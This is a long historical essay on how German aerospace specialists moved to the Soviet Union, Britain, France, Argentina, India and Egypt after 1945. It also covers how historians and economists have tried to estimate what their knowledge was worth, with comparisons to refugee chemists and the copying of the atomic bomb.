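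Brandner's group turned a German turbojet into a working turboprop and took part in the early design of the TV-12. But most of the Germans had left Kuibyshev by the end of 1953, more than a year before the TV-12 flew on a Tu-95. Kuznetsov's engineers had to make the engine reliable enough for service and get it into mass production, using heat-resistant alloys developed in the Soviet Union.

The German contribution to the NK-12 is much easier to demonstrate than any German contribution to the R-7, because German and Soviet engineers at Kuibyshev worked on successive versions of the same engine in the same plant. It remains uncertain how much the Soviet engineers redesigned in the final version. Someone with access to the plant's archive could compare the drawings of the TV-2 and the TV-12 and see who signed them.

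Some of the smaller groups achieved less. Manfred Gerlach's group at Tushino continued to develop a 24-cylinder aircraft diesel, although jets were making large piston engines obsolete, and the engine never flew. The instrument group at Kuibyshev did better, testing an autopilot in an American B-25 bomber in 1949. The plant's director reported excellent results, although he had an interest in saying so. The group also made control equipment for a Soviet cruise missile.

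### Baade's bombers and the 152 airliner

Brunolf Baade, a former Junkers engineer, led the larger of the two aircraft teams at Podberezye, about 100 kilometres north of Moscow. By early 1947 the plant also employed about 1,500 Russians, mainly in production. Germans led the design work and headed 8 of the 15 workshops. Baade's team therefore had far more control over its projects than the missile designers on Gorodomlya had over theirs.

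The team began with the EF-131, a bomber with forward-swept wings developed from the wartime Junkers Ju 287. The Ju 287's designer, Hans Wocke, was also at Podberezye. By the cosine rule, forward sweep reduces drag just as well as backward sweep, but lift twists the outer part of a forward-swept wing upwards, which increases the lift and twists the wing further. Above a certain speed the wing breaks off. Designers could prevent this by making the wing stiffer, but with the metals of the time that also made it heavier.

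The EF-131, a bomber with forward-swept wings, needed six Jumo 004 engines. For its successor, the EF-140, Baade's team used two much more powerful Soviet engines but kept the forward sweep from its wartime work, while most of the world adopted backward sweep. The team then designed a new bomber, the 150, with swept-back wings. The 150 flew, but Soviet bureaus were designing competing aircraft, and the Soviet Union chose the Tupolev Tu-16 and put none of Baade's bombers into production.

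Mick notes that teams like Baade's kept their corporate identity after their old company no longer existed. In the mid-1950s Baade and many of his colleagues returned to East Germany, whose government wanted an aircraft industry. At Dresden they designed a jet airliner, the 152, which resembled the 150 bomber. The first prototype even had the bomber's landing gear, with one set of wheels behind the other under the fuselage. It flew in December 1958 on Soviet engines because the East German engines were not ready.

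On its second flight, in March 1959, the prototype crashed and killed its crew of four. Another prototype flew briefly in 1960, but in 1961 the government cancelled the airliner and closed the industry. The Soviet Union, the most important potential customer, had its own jet airliners and did not order the 152. Baade had an experienced team and strong political support in Dresden, but East Germany was too small to provide all the suppliers and buyers that an airliner needs.

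### What made each route work

Documents were enough to transfer the swept wing because its main idea can be written in one line of trigonometry and the companies that received the data could check it. Boeing's engineers could test a swept model in their own wind tunnel, so they did not have to trust Schairer's letter or know how the Germans had made their measurements. The tests would also have exposed a mistake in the German data before anyone built an aircraft. Captured documents are less useful when checking them requires building a factory.

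Hardware and documents were enough to copy the Nene because the Soviet Union already had an aircraft-engine industry. Soviet engineers had copies of the Nene in aircraft after 18 months, but took a little over five years to get the R-1 into service, even though Germans helped them much more with the missile. Entering service comes later than a first installation, but this probably explains only part of the difference. Soviet factories had built huge numbers of aircraft engines during the war, and Klimov's wartime engines descended from a French design that the Soviet Union had licensed in the 1930s. The R-1's builders had to create much of their supply chain as they went.

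The Soviet Union needed the German specialists for the turboprop because it had no finished engine of that size to copy. For years, the designers had to keep making new decisions as they built, tested and changed the engine. France used another team from BMW in much the same way to develop its ATAR turbojet. At Kuibyshev the specialists also had workers, test equipment and a Soviet staff who could continue the work after the specialists left. The bomber program there was important enough to continue after its first prototype crashed.

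## German teams in Britain, France, Argentina, India and Egypt, 1945–1970

Engineers with much the same training as the Germans at Kuibyshev also went to countries that could offer them less. Britain had a large aircraft industry but little money and no firm plan for a long-range rocket. French engine makers had not developed a turbojet. Argentina, India and Egypt wanted modern fighters before they had much industry to build them.

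### Operation Backfire

In May 1945 Joan Bernard, of the British Army's women's service, suggested having Germans assemble and fire V-2s for British observers. Officials in London supported the idea because launching was complicated and they wanted the Germans to demonstrate it "before they lost their skill". *German Engineers* (Becklake, 1993) describes how the Army gathered about 600 Germans near Cuxhaven, on the North Sea coast. About 130 of them had launched V-2s in the war, and another 85 were scientists and engineers who had worked on the missile at Peenemünde, most of them on loan from an American internment camp. The British kept the launch crews apart from the engineers to check each group's account against the other's.

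Most of the captured missiles lacked parts, mainly from the guidance and control systems, and search parties had to look all over Germany for the missing ones. The Army had planned 30 launches but completed only eight missiles and fired three. Becklake dates the firings to between 2 and 5 October 1945. But Hunt, in *Lost In Space*, describes a failure on 1 October, a success on the 2nd and a last launch on the 15th, which senior Allied officers watched and an Army unit filmed. The film and the audience make Hunt's date for the last launch more credible.

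In Operation Backfire, the British learned how to launch the V-2, which they did not intend to build. They recorded the procedure in a five-volume report and shipped the five unlaunched V-2s to Britain. Design work on Blue Streak, Britain's own long-range missile, began only in 1954, and Becklake calls Backfire a dead end for British rocketry.

About 50 Germans stayed on at Cuxhaven with little to do, and British officials repeatedly told them that Britain had no further work for them. The Ministry of Supply released them on 1 May 1946. Some then began negotiating with the French government, which wanted the strongest possible team of V-2 engineers. French officials in Paris settled all the terms in three days and prepared contracts for 50 people.

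Within ten days of releasing the Germans, the ministry changed its mind and offered contracts to 15 of them. *German rocket engineers in Britain* (Becklake, 2006) traces what happened to these men. Only two accepted readily, and two more came to Britain after first signing with the French. At least six joined the French, one joined the Soviets, two refused, and the ministry could not immediately find another two.

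### Rocket specialists in Britain

Becklake lists 39 German rocket specialists working in British defence establishments in January 1948. Six worked on submarine propulsion for the Navy at Barrow, a shipbuilding town. The other 33 were at the rocket engine development site at Westcott, the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, and a former gunpowder factory in Waltham Abbey. They worked alone or in small groups, usually on contracts of six or twelve months, and the sites exchanged little information in the first years. British companies starting rocket work had hardly any direct contact with the Germans.

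The German engineers' clearest contribution was in engines that used hydrogen peroxide. The V-2 had used peroxide only to drive its pumps, but the Walter company in Kiel had burned fuel with it in aircraft and submarine engines. Peroxide, unlike liquid oxygen, does not boil away at normal temperatures. Several Walter engineers went to Westcott, where the German team's Beta engine led to the Gamma engines of two British rockets, the Black Knight test vehicle and the Black Arrow satellite launcher. Black Arrow put a satellite into orbit in 1971, after the government had cancelled the rocket programme.

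Becklake estimates that the Germans' experience saved Britain about 18 months of research and development, but he does not show how he arrived at this figure, so it is best read as an informed judgement. Otherwise he thinks they had little long-term influence, and he largely agrees with a former head of Farnborough's space department who said that none of them were "anything special". At least a third were really engineering assistants or draughtsmen. He makes an exception for a few, including Johannes Schmidt, who had led development of the engine for a German rocket fighter. Schmidt died in November 1947 when a German rocket unit exploded on a test stand at Westcott.

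The low rank of many of the Germans is only part of the explanation. A draughtsman is much more useful in a team designing an engine than on his own. Walter Kolterman, one of the men Becklake singles out at Westcott, was an expert welder rather than a scientist or engineer, and his skill was invaluable in the early years. Britain also had Walter Riedel. Hunt identifies him as the V-2's chief designer, although Becklake calls him "Riedel III", a label Peenemünde used for a different man with the same surname.

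Splitting up the Germans probably did some harm, but keeping them together would not have been enough. Johannes Gievers, a leading German specialist in inertial guidance, worked with ten former colleagues in a Navy laboratory at Teddington. The Navy was not enthusiastic, and the team went home in 1950. Hans Ziebland, by contrast, built a long career at Waltham Abbey after the other four Germans there had left. He studied heat transfer in rocket engines, which his employers needed to understand no matter which rockets they built.

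Becklake thinks the Germans had little influence most probably because Britain had no ambition in rocketry beyond defensive missiles. Hunt's account supports this. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that long-range rockets had any strategic value, and the Royal Air Force preferred bombers. The Army asked for a rocket with a range of up to 300 miles, but the idea never got beyond discussion papers. Britain was nearly bankrupt, but the government could still find money for a weapon it wanted badly enough, as it did in 1947 when it committed £100 million to nuclear warheads.

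### Küchemann and Concorde's wing

German aerodynamicists did much better at Farnborough than German rocket engineers did. In late 1946 Farnborough offered contracts to 26 aviation experts. Adolf Busemann soon left for the United States, but Dietrich Küchemann stayed, took British citizenship and became head of the aeronautics department in 1966. Küchemann and his German colleagues Johanna Weber and Karl Doetsch played a leading role in designing Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, according to Becklake.

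An airliner that cruises at twice the speed of sound needs a thin wing with a short span, but this shape normally produces too little lift for a safe landing. Designers usually tried to keep air flowing smoothly along a wing's surface, but Küchemann and Weber studied narrow triangular wings with sharp leading edges, where the air breaks away and rolls up into two steady vortices above the wing. The low pressure inside the vortices adds lift, so Concorde could take off and land without the flaps that other airliners use. Maltby (1968), in *The Development of the Slender Delta Concept*, calls this a completely new approach to aerodynamic design.

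In *Aircraft Shapes and Their Aerodynamics for Flight at Supersonic Speeds* (1960), Küchemann compared three possible layouts, including the slender wing. He required each to keep the same type of flow over its whole range of speeds. He was working on supersonic aircraft design before Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962.

Küchemann developed his ideas for Concorde's wing with British colleagues and wind tunnels, years after he had left Göttingen, so the design did not come from captured German files. He was a very good researcher, and his value to Britain kept growing after he had told his hosts what he already knew. Farnborough could use him because aerodynamics was its main business and Britain had companies that built aircraft.

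### Oestrich and the ATAR engine

In 1944, French engine makers had a distinguished past but no practical experience with turbojets. Lasserre (2005), in *Un demi-siècle d'aéronautique en France*, describes factories wrecked by bombing, stripped by the Germans, or out of date. The companies could still make piston engines, and had built more than 10,000 for Germany during the occupation. The largest company, Gnome et Rhône, had made BMW engines. The state nationalized it in 1945 and renamed it SNECMA.

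Hermann Oestrich had led development of the BMW 003 jet engine. In the summer of 1945 Allied officials moved him back and forth between Munich and England. The Americans then offered jobs to him and a team of his choice, but the offer did not include their families, according to *SNECMA Turbomeca Atar / M26 / Super Atar* (2025), a page on an aviation enthusiasts' site. French agents smuggled him out of the American zone, and by September he was working in a former Dornier factory at Rickenbach, in the French zone. The site puts his team at about 200, including engineers from other German firms, while *Autour de l'Atar* (2024), a book review on the French flying site AeroVFR, gives about 170.

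The new engine took its name, ATAR, from the initials of the Rickenbach workshop. AeroVFR traces the design to the BMW 003, while other accounts trace it to the BMW 018, a larger engine that BMW had not finished. Either way, the group was continuing its own wartime work. But the group could not get enough raw materials, machine tools or skilled workers at Rickenbach, and in 1946 the French moved it to Decize, in central France.

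At Decize, French engineers joined the group, which took its orders directly from the state's aeronautical technical service. The first ATAR ran in 1948. In 1950 the group became part of SNECMA, and Oestrich became the company's technical director. Lasserre says the merger went well because both the German and the French engineers were good. As a former government engine official, he had some interest in a success story, but the production figures support his account. SNECMA built more than 5,360 ATARs between 1952 and 1994, for aircraft such as the Mirage III and the Super Étendard. Thrust rose from 1,700 to 7,200 kilograms over the engine's life. French engineers did a growing share of the later work, so Oestrich's group deserves the main credit only for the early versions.

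The French state also financed competing jet and turboprop projects, including designs that French engineers had worked on secretly during the occupation. It soon dropped those wartime designs, and by 1952 it had also stopped two large turboprops that SNECMA's own staff had designed. This suggests that Oestrich's experience made a difference, since his French competitors had public money too.

German experience did not guarantee a realistic design, however. Another German group, under Friedrich Nallinger of Daimler-Benz, worked for the French company Turboméca on a turbojet with about 7,000 kilograms of thrust. Lasserre calls it very ambitious, and the ATAR reached that level only in its last versions. Turboméca did better with small turbines, which it also developed with much German help.

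Oestrich's group also had time to develop the ATAR. Hispano-Suiza was making Rolls-Royce engines under licence, including the Nene, so the air force could have jet fighters before the ATAR was ready. The state provided large test facilities and kept paying to correct faults after an engine entered service. As Lasserre points out, engine designers of the period could not calculate everything in advance and had to improve earlier models in small steps. A government that stopped paying after the first prototype would have lost most of the benefit.

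### From Vernon to Ariane

According to O'Reagan, French civilian officials had argued that a scientist who moved abroad alone would achieve little. The French Army avoided this problem by hiring a group of rocket engineers, whom it put in a new laboratory at Vernon, northwest of Paris. AeroVFR's *Quand la France recrutait des scientifiques nazis…* (2025) reports that the army built houses for their families, away from French neighbours who were still living on ration cards.

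One of the engineers was Karl-Heinz Bringer, a propulsion specialist who had taken part in Backfire and was among the 15 people the British had tried to hire in May 1946. He arrived at Vernon in 1947. The Army at first wanted the group to recreate the V-2, according to *Comment la France est devenue une puissance spatiale*, an article from AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans. That plan was not carried out, and in March 1949 the Army's weapons directorate ordered a study of a small research rocket instead, according to *Early French EOLE, Veronique and Vesta rocket programs* on the enthusiast site b14643.eu.

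The result was Véronique, which weighed about a tenth as much as the V-2 and carried instruments to high altitudes. Gas pressure pushed its propellants into the combustion chamber, so it did not need a turbopump like the V-2's. France could afford such a rocket, and building it kept the group busy until the government wanted something bigger. In 1965 the French rocket Diamant put a satellite into orbit. Its first-stage engine came from Vernon and also worked without a turbopump.

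That method does not suit very large engines, because tanks strong enough to hold the pressure are too heavy. In 1965 engineers at Vernon began work on an engine with a turbopump. Its thrust started at 190 kilonewtons, less than that of the V-2's engine, and reached 540 by 1971, according to *Viking engine*, a page from DLR, Germany's aerospace research centre. Named Viking, the engine powered the first Ariane, the European satellite launcher, in 1979. Manufacturers had built more than 1,000 Vikings by the time the Ariane 4 program ended in 2003, according to DLR's *The Viking engine*.

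Bringer contributed to the engines of Véronique, Diamant and the first Ariane, according to AASSDN. Ariane's Viking engine first flew more than thirty years after he came to Vernon and burned different propellants from the V-2, so it contained little wartime technology. The working group at Vernon stayed together, so French engineers could learn from Bringer and then take over, much as Americans did at Huntsville.

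If Bringer had accepted the British offer, he would probably have had a career like Riedel's, publishing competent work on combustion chambers in a country that built few large rockets. Britain and France had access to many of the same people in the spring of 1946, but France made its offer sooner and on better terms, and then kept giving them rockets to build.

### Kurt Tank in Argentina and India

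Kurt Tank had been chief designer at Focke-Wulf and was responsible for the Fw 190, one of Germany's best wartime fighters. In 1947 he moved to Argentina, where President Juan Perón wanted a modern air force. A group of his former colleagues joined him at the state aircraft factory in Córdoba. Their fighter, the Pulqui II, had swept wings and developed ideas from the Ta 183, a Focke-Wulf jet that had never flown. The Pulqui II used a Rolls-Royce Nene engine and first flew in June 1950.

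Like the Pulqui II, the Soviet MiG-15 had swept wings and a Nene-type engine. Argentina completed five Pulqui IIs. Crashes in 1951 and 1952 killed two pilots and slowed the testing, but many successful fighters had fatal accidents early on. The main difference was that Soviet factories were already mass-producing the MiG-15, while workers in Córdoba built each Pulqui II prototype largely by hand and depended on imports for the engine and much else.

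By 1953 Argentina was short of foreign currency. Lack of money and suppliers had already made large-scale production of Tank's fighter unlikely when the armed forces overthrew Perón in September 1955. The new government did not keep Tank's team. In 1960 the air force bought used American F-86 Sabres, which cost less than setting up production of a local fighter.

Tank moved to India in 1956 with a smaller team of about 18 Germans. They worked in Bangalore for Hindustan Aircraft, which had a small design office and had designed a propeller trainer but never a jet fighter. Their fighter-bomber, the HF-24 Marut, first flew in June 1961. India built 147 of them and used them in the 1971 war with Pakistan. The Marut was the only aircraft Tank designed after 1945 that went into production.

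The Marut's airframe flew well, but it never got the engine Tank had designed it for. This was a more powerful version of the British Orpheus with an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. The manufacturer wanted India to help pay for that version, and India declined. The Marut therefore flew with two ordinary Orpheus engines, which India was already making under licence for another fighter, and it could barely exceed the speed of sound. India looked for a replacement engine in several countries, including the Soviet Union, without success.

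A German-led team could therefore teach Indian engineers to design and build an airframe in about five years, but it could not give India an engine, which needed different specialists and probably more money than the Marut itself. India could have paid for the Orpheus, so the engine problem was partly the result of a political decision about how much one fighter was worth.

### Egypt's fighter and rockets

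Around 1960 President Gamal Abdel Nasser's government in Egypt tried to avoid India's problem by recruiting several hundred Germans and Austrians to work on a fighter, a jet engine and ballistic missiles at the same time. Willy Messerschmitt had begun the fighter, the HA-300, in Spain, and Egypt took it over when Spain lost interest. Ferdinand Brandner, who had led the turboprop group at Kuibyshev, was responsible for the engine.

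The HA-300 first flew in March 1964 with an Orpheus as a temporary engine. Brandner's engine, the E-300, was meant to produce much more thrust, and India sent a Marut to Egypt to test it in flight. The E-300 flew in the Marut, but the version of the HA-300 designed for it never flew. Egypt cancelled the fighter in 1969. The country had lost a war with Israel two years earlier, had little money, and could get proven MiG-21s from the Soviet Union.

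Brandner's two projects show how much the host country matters. At Kuibyshev he could rely on Soviet engineers and suppliers, and an important bomber needed the engine. In Egypt he had to set up much of the engine industry himself, and the customer could buy a better aircraft abroad.

Egypt had also tried to develop rockets in the 1950s with Rolf Engel, who had earlier recruited engineers from Peenemünde for French aeronautical research. Wolfgang Pilz led much of the larger effort that followed. He had worked at Vernon, and seems to be the Pilz who turned down a British contract in 1946. In July 1962 Egypt launched several missiles and then paraded others through Cairo. But the program never had a guidance system accurate enough to make the missiles useful weapons. Pilz was a propulsion engineer, and Egypt had too few guidance specialists and no industry that could make precise gyroscopes.

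Israel's intelligence service tried to frighten the Germans away. Letter bombs in November 1962 badly injured Pilz's secretary and killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. West Germany encouraged the specialists to accept jobs at home, and by the mid-1960s most of the leading ones had left. The team's lack of skill in guidance would probably have limited the missiles anyway, but politics ended the work before the team could show whether it could solve the problem.

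### Comparing the projects

| Project | German team | Host industry | Funding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British rockets | 33, at three sites | Strong in aircraft, new to large rockets | Small, with no long-range missile until 1954 | Peroxide engines for two rockets |
| Concorde's wing | Küchemann and a few colleagues | Large, with good wind tunnels | Steady | An airliner in service |
| ATAR | 170 to 200 | Damaged, but experienced with piston engines | Steady for decades | More than 5,360 engines |
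| Vernon rockets | Up to 50 hired from Cuxhaven, and others | A new Army laboratory | Modest at first, then growing | Véronique, Diamant and the Viking engine |
| Pulqui II | A few dozen | One state factory, with imported engines | Uncertain from 1953 | Five aircraft |
| Marut | About 18 | One state factory with a small design office | Steady for the airframe, little for an engine | 147 underpowered aircraft |
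| HA-300 | Part of several hundred in Egypt | Mostly new factories | Ended in 1969 | Prototypes only |
| Egyptian rockets | Part of the same several hundred | Mostly new factories | Faded by the mid-1960s | Test launches without usable guidance |

Eight projects are enough to disprove some simple claims. An experienced team with a good design can still fail to deliver a product, as Tank's team did in Argentina. A country also does not always need a large team, since Küchemann worked with only a few German colleagues.

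These cases are too few to show which condition mattered most, because several conditions changed together. Both French teams stayed together and had steady funding, while the British rocket specialists had neither. No country gave scattered rocket specialists a large, long-term budget, so the effect of scattering them cannot be separated from the effect of funding. Steady funding can also result from success, because governments are more willing to keep paying for an engine that works.

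## How later scholars have estimated what the specialists were worth

A historian estimating what the specialists were worth needs to know how the receiving country would have done without them, and no country provides a clean comparison. Cassidy notes that the victors took weapons, documents and personnel together. The victors also spent much more on missiles after 1950 than before, so the Korean War may explain as much of that decade's faster progress as the specialists from Peenemünde do.

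Another problem is how to value denying specialists to the Soviet Union. A specialist who did little useful work in the United States may still have been worth his salary if he would otherwise have designed gyroscopes in Moscow. His value would then depend on how much he would have improved Soviet missiles, which nobody can measure. Governments also had reasons to misstate how much the Germans contributed, as the dispute over the R-7 showed.

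### The ten-billion-dollar figure

The best-known valuation began with an accusation by the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In early 1947 he said that the United States and Britain had taken about $10 billion in hidden reparations, in the form of German patents and industrial knowledge. The charge was useful to him because the Soviet Union was openly removing German factories. American and British representatives admitted taking the material but replied that they sold their reports to anyone, including the Soviet Union. State Department officials dismissed the figure as fantastic.

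The American historian John Gimbel revived the $10 billion estimate in 1990, in a book on the American program that drew on ten years of archival research. He wanted to correct the common belief that the United States had taken no reparations from Germany. O'Reagan quotes him admitting that he was "no closer to a precise evaluation" than anyone else, but Gimbel still thought the figure was "probably not far from the mark". Much of the later literature has adopted his methods and conclusions.

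Those methods go back to the 1940s. Companies told the American agencies how much research they thought the German material had saved them, usually without explaining how they had calculated this. The agencies, which needed to justify their budgets, collected these statements and built larger estimates from them. In its final report of July 1947, FIAT put the benefit to American industry in the billions of dollars and suggested that government and industry would get back 1,000 times what the project had cost. It made this claim within months of Molotov's accusation, which another part of the American government was denying. FIAT conceded in the same report that American industry had generally seemed far ahead of Germany's.

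O'Reagan has two objections to such sums. The first is that knowledge is not like machinery, so the cost of research is a poor measure of what either side gained or lost. If an investigator copies the results of research that cost a German firm a million marks, his own country gains nothing until somebody reads, understands and uses the copy. The German firm still has the original and may have lost nothing.

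O'Reagan's second objection is that most investigators found little they wanted. Gimbel knew of such complaints, including one from a former investigator who wrote to him in 1981 about the "great disappointment" of the American teams, but he gave them little weight. He had some reason for caution, since companies could gain from disparaging German technology. The American machine tool builders wanted German machines for study but did not want museums to exhibit them, in case the public concluded they were better than American ones. O'Reagan thinks such motives played a minor part at most, because the disappointment appears in so many trade journals and in the letters of so many firms. He is probably right about ordinary industry, but his evidence is much less relevant to rockets and high-speed aerodynamics, where he accepts that German work was important.

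The value of a technology also depends on circumstances, which a single dollar figure can't show. German chemical firms had developed ways to make motor fuel from coal because they expected oil to run short, and the Nazi government paid for more of this work to end its reliance on imports. The process was impressive, but it was worth little to a country with cheap oil until the oil embargo of the 1970s.

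The economic historian Volker Hentschel (1992) went further than O'Reagan in his review of Gimbel's *Science, Technology, and Reparations*. He praised its account of how the program worked but found nothing conclusive in it about the benefit to the American economy or the damage to the German one. He did not blame Gimbel, because the archives could not contain figures for either and nobody could calculate them without wildly speculative assumptions. He recommended keeping unfounded estimates out of the literature altogether.

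Another reason to follow that advice here is that Molotov was talking about patents and industrial knowledge, most of which reached American firms on paper. Even if $10 billion were correct, it would not be an estimate of what the specialists were worth.

### Neufeld's survey and Giffard's review

Michael Neufeld's 2012 article "The Nazi Aerospace Exodus" traces where the specialists went instead of estimating what their knowledge was worth. According to a summary by the blogger Logan, Neufeld describes how the four victors had first choice of the specialists, and how teams later went to Spain, Argentina, Egypt and India to help with modernization.

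To find out who had come to the United States, Neufeld and an intern went through the first part of the alphabet in the JIOA's case files, about 225 names. Of these, 128 had immigrated under Paperclip and related programs, and 87 of those immigrants (68 percent) were aerospace specialists. Applying the same rate of immigration to all 1,704 files gives about 970 arrivals, which agrees well with Neufeld's published estimates of 900 to 1,000 or more. The Air Force sponsored about 45 percent of the immigrants in the sample, so the impression that Paperclip was mainly about rockets is wrong.

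A headcount shows where knowledge could have gone, but not how much of it the recipients used. Neufeld also found that historians had studied the United States and the Soviet Union far more thoroughly than Britain, France or the poorer countries. A worldwide estimate of the specialists' effect would therefore have the weakest evidence for several of the countries where they might have made the most difference.

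Hermione Giffard, a historian of jet engines, pointed out to Neufeld that British and American companies were less interested in German engines because their own designs were already advanced. France had no such designs, so a BMW engineer was worth more there. In *Exploiting Nazi Science and Technology and the History of Technology Transfer* (2020), Giffard later reviewed the field as part of the wider history of technology transfer. O'Reagan argues for the same approach. He thinks historians should use the episode to learn what makes a transfer succeed, instead of assuming that this one succeeded and asking how much it was worth.

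### The refugee chemists

Economists have produced a much more rigorous estimate for a different group of German-speaking migrants. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and in 1938 it extended the dismissals to Austria. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, estimated how the chemists who fled to the United States affected American invention.

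They began with all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The authorities dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. The economists then searched American patents from 1920 to 1970 for the names of all 535. The patents they found fell into 166 of the Patent Office's technology classes. Sixty of these contained at least one patent by a refugee in the United States, and the other 106 contained only patents by other German chemists.

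The economists measured how much patenting by American inventors changed after 1933 in the refugees' 60 classes, then subtracted the change in the other 106 over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the Depression or the war. It also allows for the possibility that every field in which Germans had been strong was about to grow in the United States. By this measure, patenting in the refugees' classes increased by 31 percent.

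The method could still mislead if the refugees had moved into fields that were going to grow anyway. The economists therefore predicted the fields in which the refugees would be active from the dismissed chemists' patents before 1933, when nobody could have chosen a field with emigration in mind. When they compared patenting using these predictions, the estimate rose to 71 percent.

The higher figure suggests that the refugees ended up in less promising fields. Moser and colleagues think antisemitism is part of the reason. Du Pont, for example, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. British universities had also hired some of the most prominent refugees first.

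In the published version of the study (Moser, Voena and Waldinger 2014), the 31 percent increase corresponds to at least 75 extra patents a year in each class, compared with an average of 241 in the classes of other German chemists. Patenting in the two groups of classes had followed similar trends before 1933, and the gap between them was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

Multiplying 75 by the 60 classes gives about 4,500 extra patents a year. The true number of inventions is smaller, because one patent can count in several classes. But the refugees received only about ten patents a year at their peak, so nearly all the increase must have come from other people. Moser and colleagues found that new inventors entered these fields, while Americans already working in them did not become more productive. Most of the new inventors had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. The refugees'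 co-inventors also became more active, and so did the co-inventors of those co-inventors.

Twenty-six people seem too few to have caused the whole effect. Moser and colleagues suggest that a larger number of younger refugee chemists worked in the same fields as the professors, so the effect probably comes from that wider group. The estimate is smaller when they account for each class's earlier trend, but there is still an increase.

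Applying the 31 percent to Paperclip or to the Germans in the Soviet Union would be a mistake, because chemists usually patent their inventions, while military engineers often work in secret. Moser and colleagues left out the refugee physicists, including those on the atomic bomb project, for this reason.

A more serious difficulty is how the specialists were chosen. The Nazis dismissed the chemists for reasons unrelated to American plans for chemistry, which is why the comparison works. But the American and Soviet governments picked rocket engineers because they wanted rockets, and then spent heavily on developing them. Even if every missile design and test result were public, scholars could not tell how much of a sharp rise in rocketry after 1945 came from the Germans and how much from the money.

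The two groups also had different opportunities to pass on what they knew. Many refugee professors taught students and worked openly with American colleagues for decades. The Germans at Huntsville had similar opportunities and trained young Americans who later ran the laboratories, but those on Gorodomlya had almost none after 1948. The chemists' influence peaked about twenty years after the dismissals, by which time the Soviet Union had sent its rocket specialists home.

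Other migrations have had different effects. Moser and colleagues cite the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same fields moved to the United States. The two groups may have been competing for a fixed number of journal pages and other resources. Gröttrup's G-1 competed with Korolev's R-2 in a similar way, so German help could slow a Soviet project as well as speed it up.

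### Years saved on the V-2

In the Soviet case, the specialists' worth is easier to measure in time than in money, because the R-1 was a copy of the V-2. The comparison below counts the V-2's development from July 1936, by which time von Braun's group had begun planning the missile, to its first combat use, which the National WWII Museum dates to 8 September 1944. It counts the R-1's from July 1945, when Chertok set up Institute RABE, to its entry into service on 28 November 1950.

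| Stage | V-2 in Germany | R-1 in the Soviet Union | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first successful flight | 6.3 years (to 3 October 1942) | 3.3 years (to 10 October 1948) | 3.0 |
| First successful flight to use or service | 1.9 years | 2.1 years | −0.2 |
| Start to use or service | 8.2 years | 5.4 years | 2.8 |

Going by these dates, the Soviet Union saved just under three years, all of it before the first successful flight. Getting from that flight to service took about as long as it had in Germany. The second row is less reliable than the first, because Germany rushed an imperfect missile into a war it was losing, while the Soviet army had time to argue about accuracy.

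Other starting dates give larger savings. Stalin's decree of May 1946 is a reasonable starting point for the Soviet program, since no ministry had wanted the missile before then. Using that date reduces the Soviet time to 4.5 years. Counting the German work from 1932, when von Braun began building small rockets for the Army, raises the German time to about twelve years. Together these changes increase the saving to more than seven years. But Soviet engineers had also been building small rockets since 1933, so the 1936 date is a fairer comparison.

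None of these figures is the contribution of the specialists alone. Let N be the number of years the Soviet Union would have needed with nothing from Germany, and P the number it would have needed with the captured papers and missiles but no German staff. Then:

years saved by everything German = N − 5.4

years saved by the specialists = P − 5.4

Assuming that the papers and missiles did not slow the work down, the specialists cannot have saved more time than the whole German package did. If the Soviet Union would have needed the same 8.2 years as Germany without the package, the specialists saved at most 2.8 years.

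That ceiling depends on the assumed value of N. Soviet engineers might have needed less time than von Braun because they knew in 1945 that a large missile could work, which he had not known in 1936, or more time because they were working in a ruined country where the atomic bomb came first. If N were ten years, the ceiling would be 4.6. If Harrison is right that Soviet designers would probably not have built such a missile before the war even without the purges, the Soviet government might not have started one in 1945 either. In that case its main gain from Germany was a reason to begin, which this calculation leaves out.

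P is even harder to estimate. The Germans found the guidance fault in 1947, and Gröttrup's history of Peenemünde must have helped his employers avoid some mistakes. But Mishin's group had worked out much of the V-2 from wreckage, and Soviet engineers may have tested the R-1 in 1948 without any Germans present. Crediting the specialists with half of the 2.8 years would give them about 17 months. That is close to the 18 months Becklake thinks the Germans saved Britain, but the agreement means little because the half is only a guess.

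### Copying the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a useful check because two countries tried to copy the same American design with different kinds of help. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and interviews with weapons designers to examine how much of bomb-making depends on unwritten skill. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later designers would have to do something like reinvent the bomb.

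The physicists who built the first atomic bomb expected the design to be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

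In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed a package to a Soviet courier. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, notes that historians could be sure of its contents only after the Cold War. It held Fuchs's attempt at a full description of the plutonium bomb, with a detailed diagram. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave their work top priority. Yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken, as the two sociologists write in a newspaper summary of their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

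Soviet bomb designers, who had only a description, saved no time compared with the Americans, while Soviet missile engineers, who also had German staff and finished V-2s, saved about three years. This difference is weaker evidence for the value of people and hardware than it first appears, because much of the delay with the bomb came from producing plutonium, which required an enormous industrial effort whatever the designers knew. The V-2 needed alcohol and liquid oxygen, which were far easier to make.

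Britain's attempt to copy the American atomic bomb is harder to reconcile with the idea that knowledge moves with people. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, said in 1948 that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person", a remark that O'Reagan quotes with approval. Britain had several scientists who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, but its copy still took longer than the original, ran into many practical problems and ended up as a significantly different design.

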